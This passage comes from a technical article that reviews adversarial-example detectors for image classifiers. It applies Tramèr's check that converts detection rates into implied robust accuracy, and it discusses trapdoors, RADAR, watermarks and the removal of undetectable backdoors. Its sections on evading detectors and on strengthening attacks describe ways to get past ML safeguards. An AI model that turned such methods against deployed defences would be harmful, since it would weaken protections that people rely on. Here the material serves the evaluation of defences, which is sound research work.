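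The argument also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust within ε/2, an owner can flag any input if the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacked image within ε of the original had a wrong label and was not flagged. Then every image within ε/2 of it would have the same wrong label, including the midpoint between it and the original. But the midpoint is within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier labels it correctly, which is a contradiction. The detector's accuracy on ordinary images may, however, fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

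Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this relationship between detection and classification. Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with 39% guaranteed robust accuracy for perturbations of up to 4 brightness levels, and a detector with 37% for perturbations of up to 8.

### A detector that claims 90% at 8 levels

A claim that a new detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that a classifier can reach 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr made this comparison in 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so the claim would have implied an 11-point advance on a heavily studied problem.

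Classifiers have improved since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so a better attack could lower it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first, possibly because it used an older copy of the same leaderboard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims 76.63% at 8/255 for a randomised model, but this figure comes from the model's inventors, and randomised defences are notoriously hard to test.

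These figures are for 8/255, but the example needs one for 4/255. Bunzel's leading model must score between 75.28% and 93.6% at 4/255, since every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255. If its accuracy falls evenly as the budget grows, it would score about 84%. A claimed detection rate of 90% at 8/255 would still imply a better classifier than this estimate, but by about 6 points instead of 11.

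### Converting published detection rates

Most papers on detectors do not report robust accuracy, but a reader can estimate it from three error rates:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\ge\;1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{missed attacks}-\text{classifier error}$$

This calculation adds the error rates as if no image had more than one error, so the paper's actual claim may be stronger. It requires a false positive rate and a detection rate at the same threshold, so it can't be applied to the main results for neural fingerprinting, which are reported as AUCs.

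Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The table gives four cases from CIFAR-10.

| Detector's date | Budget in brightness levels | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half the budget in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | At least 96% | 85% |
| 2019 | 8 | At least 66% | 79% |
| 2018 | 20 | At least 81% | 59% |
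| 2019 | 26 | At least 80% | 44% |

Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, but the check also exposed weak tests with informed attackers. A 2021 detector missed at most 5% of such attacks on MNIST, at a false positive rate of up to 20%, with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a real image of an 8, which no detector could recognise as altered, so the test attack must have failed to find easy solutions.

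### Why the slow search matters

The search in step 2 makes the new classifier slow. Even if each of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image could change only in whole levels, from −4 to +4, there would be 9<sup>3,072</sup> candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. An owner could use gradient descent instead, but it might miss the accepted images.

A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if nobody can build an equally robust classifier that runs in a reasonable time. If extra computation during classification were known to improve robustness, a detector that implied a slow but very robust classifier would be unsurprising.

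Tramèr argues that using more computation is not a known way to make a classifier more robust, and that the main limit seems to be data. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that a more robust classifier needs more data, however much computing power is available. The classifier built from the detector needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so its extra robustness would have to come from computation alone.

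For some other artificial tasks, however, robust classification does require impractical amounts of computing. Extra computing also helps with guarantees, because an owner with unlimited time could check every image within the perturbation budget. Failing the comparison is therefore a reason to doubt a detector's claimed detection rate, but it does not prove the claim false.

The search can also provide direct evidence against a supposedly robust detector. If a tester runs it with gradient descent and finds an accepted image with the wrong label within the full budget, that image is an undetected adversarial example.

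### Which trapdoor claims the check covers

The check applies only to claims about every possible attack within a budget. It does not apply to Shan and colleagues' detection rates for six named attacks or to DARCY's results for universal triggers, because neither set of results is presented as covering every attack. Tramèr treats results against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case, which is fair only if the original papers present them that way.

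The check does apply to the stronger claim that attackers have no route except the trapdoor. On CIFAR-10 with every label protected, the trapdoored classifier was wrong on 13.1% of ordinary images, and the alarm's false positive rate was 5%. If it caught every attack within 8 levels, the system's robust accuracy would be at least

$$1-0.131-0.05-0\approx 82\%$$

That implies a classifier with 82% robust accuracy at 4 levels, compared with 79% for the best adversarially trained one in 2021. An ordinary network trained on stamped images would have slightly outperformed the best result from years of work on robust training. Because the difference is small, the check would have justified little more than suspicion.

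The 97.5% average detection rate from the static tests implies an accuracy of about 79%, the same as the 2021 record, though the conversion is rough because two of the six attacks had no fixed budget. That figure would have passed the check, yet informed attackers later evaded the detector almost every time, so passing is not evidence that a detector works. The check is least useful for detectors with classifiers of modest accuracy and high false positive rates, because both reduce the implied robustness.

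The check also doesn't apply to claims based on secrecy. Under robust accuracy, an image counts as a failure if an undetected adversarial version exists, even if no attacker could find it. An owner who hides the detector, or compares a new secret subset of neurons for each input, may concede that such versions exist and claim only that attackers can't find them.

### Defenders and attackers with limited computing power

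Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, analyse what attackers and defenders can achieve with limited computing power. Their attacker has no perturbation budget. Instead, the attacker sends a batch of inputs that must cause many errors while looking like ordinary data to the defender. They prove that every classification task that a model can learn allows at least one of the following:

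- **A watermark.** The owner trains a model together with secret test inputs that look ordinary. Someone who takes the model but has much less computing power than the owner will get many of them wrong. Someone with enough computing power to train their own model can get most of them right.
- **An adversarial defence.** The defender's system accepts ordinary batches, and either flags an attacker's batch or makes few errors on it.
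- **A transferable attack.** The attacker can produce a batch that looks ordinary and fools every defender with similar computing power.

The proof treats watermarking as a game between an owner and someone trying to remove the watermark. A good removal method can also serve as a defence. The defender uses it to answer an incoming batch, compares the answers with the original model's, and raises an alarm if they often differ.

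The theorem also implies that if an attacker can do *T* computing steps, a defender with about *T*<sup>2</sup> steps can build a defence whenever one exists under the theorem's assumptions. For example, about a trillion steps are enough against an attacker with a million.

To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues constructed a task in which half the inputs are encrypted. The attacker learns roughly where the boundary between two classes lies, picks a point near it and encrypts that point so the defender can't tell it is unusual. In their simplified calculation, the attacker's model has an error rate of 1%, while a defender with more computing power has an error rate of about 0.1% on ordinary inputs. The defender still gets about 5% of the attacker's inputs wrong, because those inputs are concentrated where errors are most likely. Unlike the ordinary classification tasks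 in the main theorem, this task allows several correct answers to one input.

A watermark in this sense differs from a trapdoor because its test inputs must look ordinary to whoever holds the model, whereas a trapdoor helps only if the owner can recognise attacks that use it. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether trapdoors can work, though it is relevant to using planted markers to identify stolen models. Głuch and colleagues prove that some simple tasks allow both a watermark and a defence, but the watermark is secure only against someone with far less computing power than the owner.

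Someone may also be able to remove planted markers without finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove even undetectable backdoors when the true labels follow a sufficiently regular mathematical rule, such as one close to a linear function. Nobody has shown that labels for photographs follow such a rule, so this result doesn't give a method for removing trapdoors from image classifiers.

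In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compare detection with mitigation, in which the defender answers correctly despite the attack, as AI-Guardian tried to do. They prove that the two are equivalent for classification when both attacker and defender have limited resources. This agrees with Tramèr's conclusion that being able to raise an alarm doesn't make classification fundamentally easier to defend. For models that generate answers, Gluch and Goldwasser construct tasks in which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

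### Detectors trained against informed attacks

Some owners train the detector on attacks designed to evade it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) introduced RADAR, which leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate network to recognise attacks. RADAR computes the training attacks with the orthogonal method of Bryniarski and colleagues, targeting both the classifier and the detector.

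Before this training, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, but an average of only 0.13 against the orthogonal attack. Afterwards, that average rose to 0.98. At a budget of 16 levels and a 5% false positive rate, only about 1% of attacks succeeded on average, and none succeeded against the ResNet-50 detector.

Tramèr's check casts doubt on these results. The ResNet-50 classifier was 93.4% accurate on ordinary images. If the detector stopped every attack within 16 levels, the system's robust accuracy would be at least 1 − 0.066 − 0.05 ≈ 88%. That implies a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8 levels, about 13 points above the best model in Bunzel's list, an advance in classification that Lapid and colleagues do not claim.

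Their own results also suggest that the attacks were too weak. The attacks generally became less successful as the budget increased. This can't be true of the best possible attacks, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use the smaller change. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success rates reached 17% at some budgets, so the low rates at 16 levels probably mean that the attacks missed adversarial examples that exist.

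The step size may be one reason. Each step could move a pixel by 7.65 levels, almost half the budget, which makes fine adjustments difficult. A tester could first reuse every successful example from the smaller budgets, then repeat the attack with smaller steps and several random starting points.

Similar detectors have a poor record. In 2020, Yin and colleagues published an adversarially trained detector whose results implied a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.85. The best known classifier had 66%. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed the detector and twelve other defences the same year. The 2026 detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, also trained on informed attacks, missed most PGD examples designed to evade it. RADAR's near-perfect results come from its inventors' own tests, so it needs to be tested with an independent attack before an owner relies on them.
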